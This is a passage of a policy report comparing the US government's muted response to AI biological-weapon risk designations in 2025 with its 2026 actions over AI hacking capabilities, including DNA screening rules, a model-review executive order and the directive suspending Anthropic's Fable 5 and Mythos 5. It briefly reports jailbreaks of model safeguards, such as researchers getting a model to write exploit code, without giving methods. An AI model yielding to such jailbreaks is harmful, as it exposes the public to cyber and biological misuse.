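| New policy on high-risk research | Early September 2025 | A policy announced on 28 July 2026, almost 11 months late |
| Strategy for research without federal money, with a proposal for any new laws needed | Early November 2025 | No separate strategy or proposal is known |

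The old research policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had already prepared for it when Trump ordered its replacement on 5 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

The status of the old screening framework remained unclear. It had made federal research money conditional on buying synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screened their orders. As late as September 2026, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a web page from ASPR, the federal health department's preparedness office, still said that agencies would revise or replace the framework. Commentators disagreed about how much of it survived. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* claims that the administration "nixed" it, whereas the Inquirer's article says only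 that Trump cast doubt on it.

DNA suppliers had reason to be confused too. On 2 October 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) warned that an official screening standard would change in eleven days, apparently under the older framework. Suppliers would have to start catching DNA with a dangerous function, even if it did not resemble anything on a government list. The government had promised guidance on how to do this but had not issued it.

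Many of the large suppliers kept screening orders voluntarily, so some checks remained during the delay. But the delay weakened the government's main means of stopping a novice who had got good instructions from a chatbot, in the same months that two companies said their chatbots might provide such instructions.

Political opposition is unlikely to explain the delay. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes rare agreement on screening, with both parties supporting it on national security grounds and industry wanting the requirements written into law. The paper also lists obstacles, including gridlock in Congress and limits on agencies' regulatory authority, but neither prevented OSTP from rewriting a framework that applied to the government's own grants.

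### What the 2026 policies require

The screening policy is stricter than the one it replaced. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with software that NIST has verified. They must verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. If a researcher breaks the rules, the whole institution can lose its federal funding for up to five years.

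The policy does not take full effect until October 2027, more than two years after the designations, and it does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about a novice acting alone, who is unlikely to have a federal grant. The policy would stop the novice only if suppliers applied the same checks to all customers. Some may do so for convenience, but those that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for the checks.

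Scientists had mixed reactions to the new rules on synthetic DNA. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University calling the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the change but pointed out that an attacker could order many short fragments from different suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules for benchtop machines do not cover those already in use, and that people can alter DNA without ordering any.

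The July 2026 research policy addresses AI more directly, but mostly leaves it alone. It ends federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* describes a change from rules based mainly on lists of pathogens to rules that could apply to any biological agent. Research that might prove dangerous can still receive funding after an independent body reviews it. Institutions with federal funding must also monitor some of their privately funded research, which covers a small part of what the missing strategy was meant to cover.

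The policy applies when scientists plan to create a dangerous agent that they designed on a computer. It does not prohibit only designing the agent, or building software that can design one, unless the work involves a country, institution or person of concern. OSTP will also convene an interagency group to follow developments that involve both AI and biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*.

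An official could defend this line by arguing that a design harms nobody until someone makes it. Synthesis screening rests on the same idea, since it also checks people at the point where information becomes physical material. But both policies let AI developers decide what information their models give out, which is what the designations were about.

### The company heads turn to Congress

While both policies were overdue, the heads of the two companies signed an open letter calling for a law. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) dates the letter to the evening of 3 June 2026. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a page by one of the organisers, lists signatories including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, Nobel laureates, national security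 experts of both parties and leaders of American DNA companies.

They asked Congress to require screening for orders of synthetic DNA and RNA, and for the equipment that makes them. In a warning about as guarded as the designations, they saw a "real possibility" that AI would erode the knowledge barriers that had kept biological weapons from people who might use them, but they did not claim that this had happened.

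The AI companies were asking for a law whose costs would fall mainly on the DNA industry, which is a reason for some scepticism. But leaders of that industry signed too. A law that bound every DNA company would help the careful ones, which lose business to competitors that skip the checks.

The letter reflects more than OSTP's delay. Even a punctual screening framework would have reached only buyers with federal money, and covering the rest probably required Congress. But under Trump's order, if the White House found that it lacked the power to extend screening to private buyers, it should have had a proposal for legislation by early November 2025. Seven months later, the company heads asked Congress for much the same thing, and none of the published accounts of the letter mentions a White House proposal.

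On 24 June, Senator Jon Ossoff cited the letter when he wrote to OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, about the risks of AI in biology and the trade in synthetic genetic material (Ossoff, 2026). OSTP was then almost eleven months late with the screening framework. Bipartisan bills were before the House and Senate, but in November NTI was still urging Congress to combine them into one and pass it.

### The administration's case

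A White House official told the reporters in August 2026 that the administration had replaced the 2024 framework because the Biden-era policy was inadequate and technically limited, despite all the staff devoted to it. The point about staffing is fair, since a team of 30 does not guarantee good rules and the much smaller group that followed eventually produced stricter ones.

NTI, which has no obvious reason to favor the administration, partly confirms the criticism of the older framework. Suppliers largely attested to their own compliance under it, whereas NIST will now test the screening software and try to fool it, and the penalties are serious. Perhaps 90 days was never enough time to design such a system. But OSTP could have kept the weaker rules clearly in force while it wrote better ones, and its reasons for wanting a stronger policy do not explain why suppliers spent more than a year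 unsure about the old one.

The administration also thought laboratories were a greater danger than amateurs. Trump opened the May 2025 order by warning that gain-of-function research could cause "widespread mortality", and he accused Biden of allowing too much of it with too little oversight. His administration has embraced the theory that Covid-19 escaped from a Chinese laboratory doing such work. In its fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the White House promised enforcement and reporting mechanisms that earlier policies had lacked.

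Scientists still dispute where the virus came from, but someone who believes that research caused the pandemic can rationally deal with laboratories first. On that view, a laboratory accident has already killed millions of people, whereas nobody is known to have died because a chatbot helped a novice. An official with these beliefs could have taken biological risk very seriously and still considered the designations a minor matter.

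In May 2025, NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* placed the order in a long tradition of presidents from both parties giving priority to biological threats, but objected that it endangered research the country needed for its own protection. The order makes it hard to call the administration simply indifferent to biosecurity, and it helps explain where the administration's attention went.

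### Whether officials believed the risk

The White House acknowledged in its AI Action Plan that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, and little in the public statements of 2025 suggests that senior officials thought otherwise. The drafters may have written this without much conviction, but nothing is known to have forced them to raise the subject. Trump's speech to the United Nations is weaker evidence that officials saw this risk, because he said he wanted to prevent biological weapons disasters and, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, presented AI as a tool to help.

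It is more plausible that officials doubted the danger would arrive soon. Dean Ball, who had advised OSTP on AI in 2025, told The Hill in April 2026 that some officials had expected AI progress to level off. Such an official could have accepted every test result for Opus 4 and still seen no urgency. The model had come close to Anthropic's threshold, but if progress was about to slow, its successors would not go far beyond that threshold. The designations were alarming mainly as a sign of what later models would do, so an official who expected progress to slow would have found them much less alarming.

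Ball's remark was about AI in general, though, and he made it almost a year after the first designation. It does not show how many officials shared this view or whether any applied it to biology. Nobody is known to have publicly dismissed either company's biological tests.

There was also some distrust of the companies' motives, as in David Sacks's attack on Anthropic that October. Vice President JD Vance had argued that the country should be sceptical when large technology companies ask for regulation, because compliance costs crush start-ups and protect established firms. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a think tank report, summarises his position but argues that biological weapons should be an exception. It notes that even Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, who usually opposes AI regulation, had acknowledged that this risk needed special attention.

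Vance's argument is about who gains from regulation, and he could have made it even if he thought the biological danger was real. It is therefore better evidence of what the administration wanted to avoid than of what it believed about the danger.

### Growth before new rules

The evidence that officials ranked growth above new safety rules is much stronger, because they said so repeatedly. They complained about regulation when they replaced Biden's AI order and again when they renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI. Even the biosecurity passage of the Action Plan opens by predicting that AI will "unlock nearly limitless potential in biology" before it turns to harmful pathogens. In the May order, Trump promised to balance preventing catastrophes with American leadership in biotechnology.

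Such a ranking is not improper. AI may help scientists find new medicines and vaccines, and hasty rules could delay them. Paul Friedrichs, a retired general who led the pandemic office under Biden and criticised the staff cuts, also told the reporters that researchers were close to curing some terrible diseases. An official could reasonably have decided that two precautionary designations did not justify new duties for developers.

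The budget is better evidence of the administration's priorities than the speeches, because its plan depended on a few small agencies. The White House had told CAISI to evaluate advanced models for weapons risks, yet according to CSIS it also proposed to cut the budgets of CAISI and NIST. The Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank cited in the Inquirer's article, found that biosecurity spending across several departments had peaked in 2024 and declined slightly in Trump's first year, with further cuts proposed. Congress decides what agencies finally receive, but an administration worried by the designations would probably have asked for more money for model testing.

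The problem remained in November 2026. The new screening policy gives NIST most of the work of writing standards, checking software and testing suppliers, all "subject to the availability of funding". Endy thought NIST had a great deal to do in very little time and was unsure it would get the money.

### Which kind of neglect

The delay to the synthesis screening framework suggests that a lack of staff, and not only a preference for growth, held officials back. They were 15 months late with it, even though screening places little burden on AI developers and the AI companies themselves supported it. If officials had wanted only to protect the AI industry, they would have had little reason to delay the framework, because they could have delivered it on time and still avoided new rules for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

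OSTP also missed the deadline for the gain-of-function policy by almost eleven months, even though the subject was a priority for Trump, who signed an order on it in his fourth month in office. The White House evidently had trouble producing biosecurity policy of any kind, most likely because it had lost its specialists, though disagreements between agencies or the difficulty of the work may also have contributed. The delays are therefore poor evidence that officials were unconcerned about AI in particular.

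But the lack of staff was also partly a choice. The administration inherited a pandemic office that was losing staff and could have refilled it at any time, but did so only in 2026, as Ebola spread in Africa. American Oversight, a watchdog group, reports that the administration appointed Sara Brenner to lead the office. A former official told NOTUS that nobody could run such an office as "an army of one". The administration apparently gave health security as a whole a low priority even before either company made its designation.

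The government's preference for growth explains why it showed so little interest in new duties for AI developers. Having 30 biosecurity specialists in the White House probably wouldn't have changed that, but they might have argued for a public statement, or at least made sure that a senior official had to decide against one.

The explanation that officials didn't believe the warnings has the least support. The record fits an administration that accepted the danger in general terms, worried more about laboratories than about AI, did not want to burden AI companies, and had let most of the relevant experts go. These reasons could explain the silence even if no one considered Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent and decided to ignore the warning, and there is no public evidence that anyone did.

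## What the federal reactions of 2026 show about the earlier silence

In 2026 the same administration responded openly to particular AI models. It set up a voluntary review of new models, and in June it restricted two Anthropic models three days after their release. Officials acted mainly out of concern about hacking, so the comparison with 2025 is imperfect, but it shows what could move this government to act and how quickly.

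### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The software at risk included systems behind power grids, banks and hospitals, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*. Before any wider release, Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies early access so they could find and repair their own weak points.

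The White House's response is known mostly from later accounts. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had spent about ten weeks, starting in late April, working on a new approach to advanced AI with OSTP, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the national security agencies. Amrith Ramkumar, who covers technology policy for The Wall Street Journal, told Sy and Hudgins of PBS NewsHour that the administration had been hands-off until Mythos "changed all of those conversations". The Philadelphia Inquirer also dates the change to that spring, when new models proved able to break into computer networks. The research for this report did not include a separate search for an official statement from April, so the White House may have said more at the time.

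In April 2026, as in May 2025, Anthropic warned about its own model and took precautions that no law required, but this time senior officials engaged with the warning. One likely reason is that agencies with access to Mythos could test it on software and see what it found. No agency could have checked as easily whether Claude Opus 4 would help a novice make a weapon.

### The June executive order

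Trump planned to sign an executive order on advanced AI on 21 May but postponed it. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, he disliked "certain aspects" of the draft and had reportedly heard from technology leaders and David Sacks, the former AI czar. CBS News later reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that Trump had said he did not want the government to slow innovation.

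The draft would have given officials more time to examine each model. Companies reportedly feared that this would delay their products or stop them from sharing models with allied countries that run their own tests. The Washington Times (2026) named Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the reported opponents, and OpenAI as a reported supporter.

Trump signed a narrower version on 2 June. Under the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may choose to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Trump also specified that this part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

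The order does not mention biology. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify through a classified assessment of their "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could guide a novice through making a virus, but was poor at hacking, would fall outside the review. Trump gave the main tasks to the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is only consulted in the review, although Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) notes that it was already running voluntary tests before release. Trump named neither the health department nor the Energy Department. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity.

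The order was therefore not a late answer to the designations. By then both companies had been warning about biological misuse for about a year, but Trump set up a review that covers only hacking ability. He may have thought CAISI's existing tests were enough for biology, but nothing in the order or the published part of the debate about it suggests that anyone raised the question.

The review is also secret. Officials finished designing it by early August, but CBS News reported in September that the White House had still not published the design. Neither the government nor a developer has to release the results or even disclose that a review took place. The public learned that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model because its chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it to Axios.

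### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June the company received a government letter ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. SecureBio writes that the Commerce Department reportedly gave it 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that fast, so it switched both models off for everyone.

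The letter did not detail the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and press accounts of the cause differ. On PBS, Sy reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told White House officials that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic later gave the same explanation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) instead attributes the directive to suspicions that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. It also mentions the Amazon finding, but describes it as a jailbreak of Mythos 5.

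The jailbreak explanation is better supported, because Anthropic and several news outlets agree on it. Anthropic did not mention a Chinese group in its later account, though it would have had an obvious reason not to publicize such a breach. Both explanations could be true, and a jailbreak would have seemed more urgent to an official who believed that a foreign group was already using the model.

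The evidence about the jailbreak was disputed from the start. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that every other model it tried, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company was defending its own product, but Ramkumar said that many security experts who had seen the report also thought the government had overreacted.

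Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering eight months earlier, sided with the government and said that the company had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". It is unclear whether he was speaking for the administration, because the Washington Examiner calls him the White House AI czar and other outlets call him the former czar. Pete Hegseth, who was part of the administration as head of the Pentagon, called the restriction "the right move".

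The dispute lasted just over two weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that the letter lifting the controls relied on promises from Anthropic, such as to report security risks and work with the government on future releases. The Commerce Department kept the right to bring them back. Fortune called the outcome a "fragile truce" in Bove (2026), *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

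Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, then wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Lutnick had held the same office in May 2025, but no similar statement from him about Opus 4 is known.

Hostility to Anthropic may have contributed to the directive. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after a quarrel over how the military could use its models. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also received a request to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Although a request is milder than an order, this one suggests that officials were worried about more than one company.

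### Biology in 2026

Biological risk received more federal attention in 2026 than in 2025, though much of it was private. In May, OpenAI told a trade publication that it had briefed the White House and several agencies on a new biodefence programme (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*). In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, citing one unnamed person, that OpenAI had recently held several meetings with the White House and about six agencies to discuss biological dangers. The two reports may describe some of the same meetings.

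At these meetings, OpenAI also offered agencies GPT-Rosalind, a restricted life-sciences model that it wanted them to use to plan for outbreaks and develop treatments. The officials may have heard as much about how AI could help biodefence as about how it could help an attacker. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the administration had "increasingly prioritized" the issue as AI improved, which implies that it had been a lower priority before.

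The Inquirer also cited an August Politico report that the White House was starting a biosecurity initiative involving its cybersecurity office and a senior official from the Department of Health and Human Services. The Inquirer did not give the initiative's aims or budget. The cybersecurity office is a surprising choice for work on pathogens, but by then the White House had few biosecurity specialists. Officials' worries about hacking had probably also made them more willing to listen to other warnings about AI.

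The research policy of July 2026 and the screening policy of November are weaker evidence of a change. Both take some account of AI, but Trump ordered them before either designation and before Mythos, so neither is a response to a particular model.

In September 2026 Anthropic made an announcement similar to the one it had made in May 2025. It said it had stopped several scientists from using Claude for research that could have contributed to biological weapons, according to CBS News. The Congressional Research Service adds that some of the users had got around the company's safeguards, including its regional restrictions, but that Anthropic did not claim they meant any harm. Neither account mentions a federal reply, though no separate search was made for one. If the government did stay silent, it did so while it was already intervening over hacking.

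Many people outside government expected biology to be next. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, told The Irish Times (2026) that he expected "a Mythos moment for AI and Bio" within a year. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026), Raj Panjabi called for the government to set clear triggers for action in advance, in addition to the companies' voluntary safeguards. A designation could have served as such a trigger in 2025 if officials had already agreed how to respond to one.

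### How the two years differed

| | The designations of 2025 | The hacking alarms of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Mainly biological weapons | Computer attacks |
| Evidence | A capability that the developers could not rule out | A demonstrated capability, with a dispute in June about the safeguards |
| Who raised the alarm | The developers | Anthropic in April, Amazon's chief executive in June |
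| Foreign access | No known report of it | Suspected access by a group linked to China, according to one outlet |
| Legal tool | An export-control law that officials are not known to have considered | Most likely the same law |

The government's reaction probably depended a great deal on the kind of danger. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk and wants the government to require more such tests, explains that hacking is easier to recognise because a model can find a flaw, write the attack and carry it out inside a computer. Someone who wants to use a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so there may never be a clear moment when a model becomes dangerous. Hacking also threatened the government directly. In the June order, Trump first told agencies to protect their own networks and then turned to the review of new models.

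Differences in evidence only partly explain why the government reacted publicly in 2026 but not in 2025. Mythos had already found and exploited serious flaws, whereas nobody had shown that Opus 4 could enable a novice to make a weapon, and this helps explain the response in April. But in June the government acted on a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor. In 2025, government testers had found universal jailbreaks, which Anthropic treats as the most serious kind, in both companies' biological safeguards. The companies repaired the weaknesses, and no agency is known to have restricted either product.

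One reason for this may be that officials were more afraid of what lay behind the safeguards in 2026. Another may be the route the warning took. In 2025 the testers reported their findings to the developers, who could fix the problems quietly. In June 2026 the head of Amazon took his warning to the White House. Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud service, so officials could hardly dismiss the warning as a rival's attempt to hurt Anthropic.

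It is hard to judge how much foreign access mattered. The AI Action Plan had already focused more on what adversaries might do with AI than on what American amateurs might do, and a suspected Chinese group would have fitted that concern. But the directive may focus on foreigners only because officials used export controls, which apply to foreign access. An official who wanted the models offline for another reason might have written much the same letter.

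The government published neither the directive nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that officials most likely used the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018. The law allows the Commerce Department to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for any activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department had often done this for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never on this scale.

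If Just Security is right, the department already had this power in May 2025. A rule about weapons of mass destruction also seems a better fit for a model that might help someone make a pathogen than for one that might help someone hack a bank. Officials could perhaps have used the power to restrict foreign access to Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent, though a court might have rejected such a broad order, and the order would not have restricted an American novice's access. The department was loosening export controls on AI at the time. In May, the month of Anthropic's designation, it announced that it would rescind President Biden's AI export rule because the rule would have "stifled American innovation".

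A missing legal tool is therefore a poor explanation for the silence, particularly as no agency needed one to comment.

### What this implies for each explanation

The models of 2026 were far more capable than those of 2025. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Officials may have applied the same standard in both years and found that only the later models met it. They may also have changed their minds or left their jobs. The government's actions in June 2026 are therefore only indirect evidence of what officials thought a year earlier.

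The contrast gives mixed support to the view that the evidence in 2025 was too weak to answer. The administration responded once a model's abilities were plain. But the June directive makes it harder to believe that officials always wait for strong evidence, since they disabled a product with hundreds of millions of users over a finding that many experts thought trivial. A defender could reply that capability was no longer in doubt after Mythos and that officials were right to be cautious about the safeguards. That is fair, but the companies also made their designations out of caution under uncertainty.

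The directive is clearer evidence against the idea that officials left safety to the companies on principle. Amodei argued in three phone calls that the jailbreak was minor, according to the Washington Examiner, but the administration overruled him. If officials had trusted Anthropic's judgement about Opus 4, they no longer did by the time of Fable 5. They still preferred voluntary arrangements where they could get them, as the executive order shows. So they may have been content with self-governance in 2025 because nothing had yet frightened them.

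The federal reactions of 2026 make it easier to believe that the government handled the designations privately, because they show that officials in this administration could take a danger from AI seriously and say very little about it. Even when officials were alarmed, they kept the review framework secret and did not publish the directive. The public heard about the directive that evening because Anthropic announced it.

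But outsiders could see signs of the private work in 2026. Within about two months of Mythos, agencies had deadlines and Trump had signed an order, after a dispute that newspapers covered. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes months of reported debate inside the administration. No comparable debate about Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent is publicly known. If the government's private work in 2025 went beyond testing, it was probably on a much smaller scale.

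The administration still favored growth after the alarm over Mythos. Trump postponed the order because he feared slowing innovation, and the version he signed gave officials less time with each model. If this preference could weaken the response to a danger officials had seen for themselves, it could easily have prevented new rules on one that the developers called unproven. It explains the lack of any comment less well, since a sentence like Lutnick's doesn't burden the industry. Dean Ball said some officials had expected AI progress to level off, and they would also have seen less reason to comment before Mythos than after it.

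The events of 2026 make the lack of biosecurity staff look somewhat more important. When hacking by AI models caused alarm, the government had the NSA, a national cyber director and a cybersecurity agency within Homeland Security, and Trump gave all three a role in his order. The White House had no equivalent group for biology, and when officials took up biological risk that summer, they involved the cybersecurity office. But officials might have reacted more strongly to hacking anyway, because they could watch a model do it.
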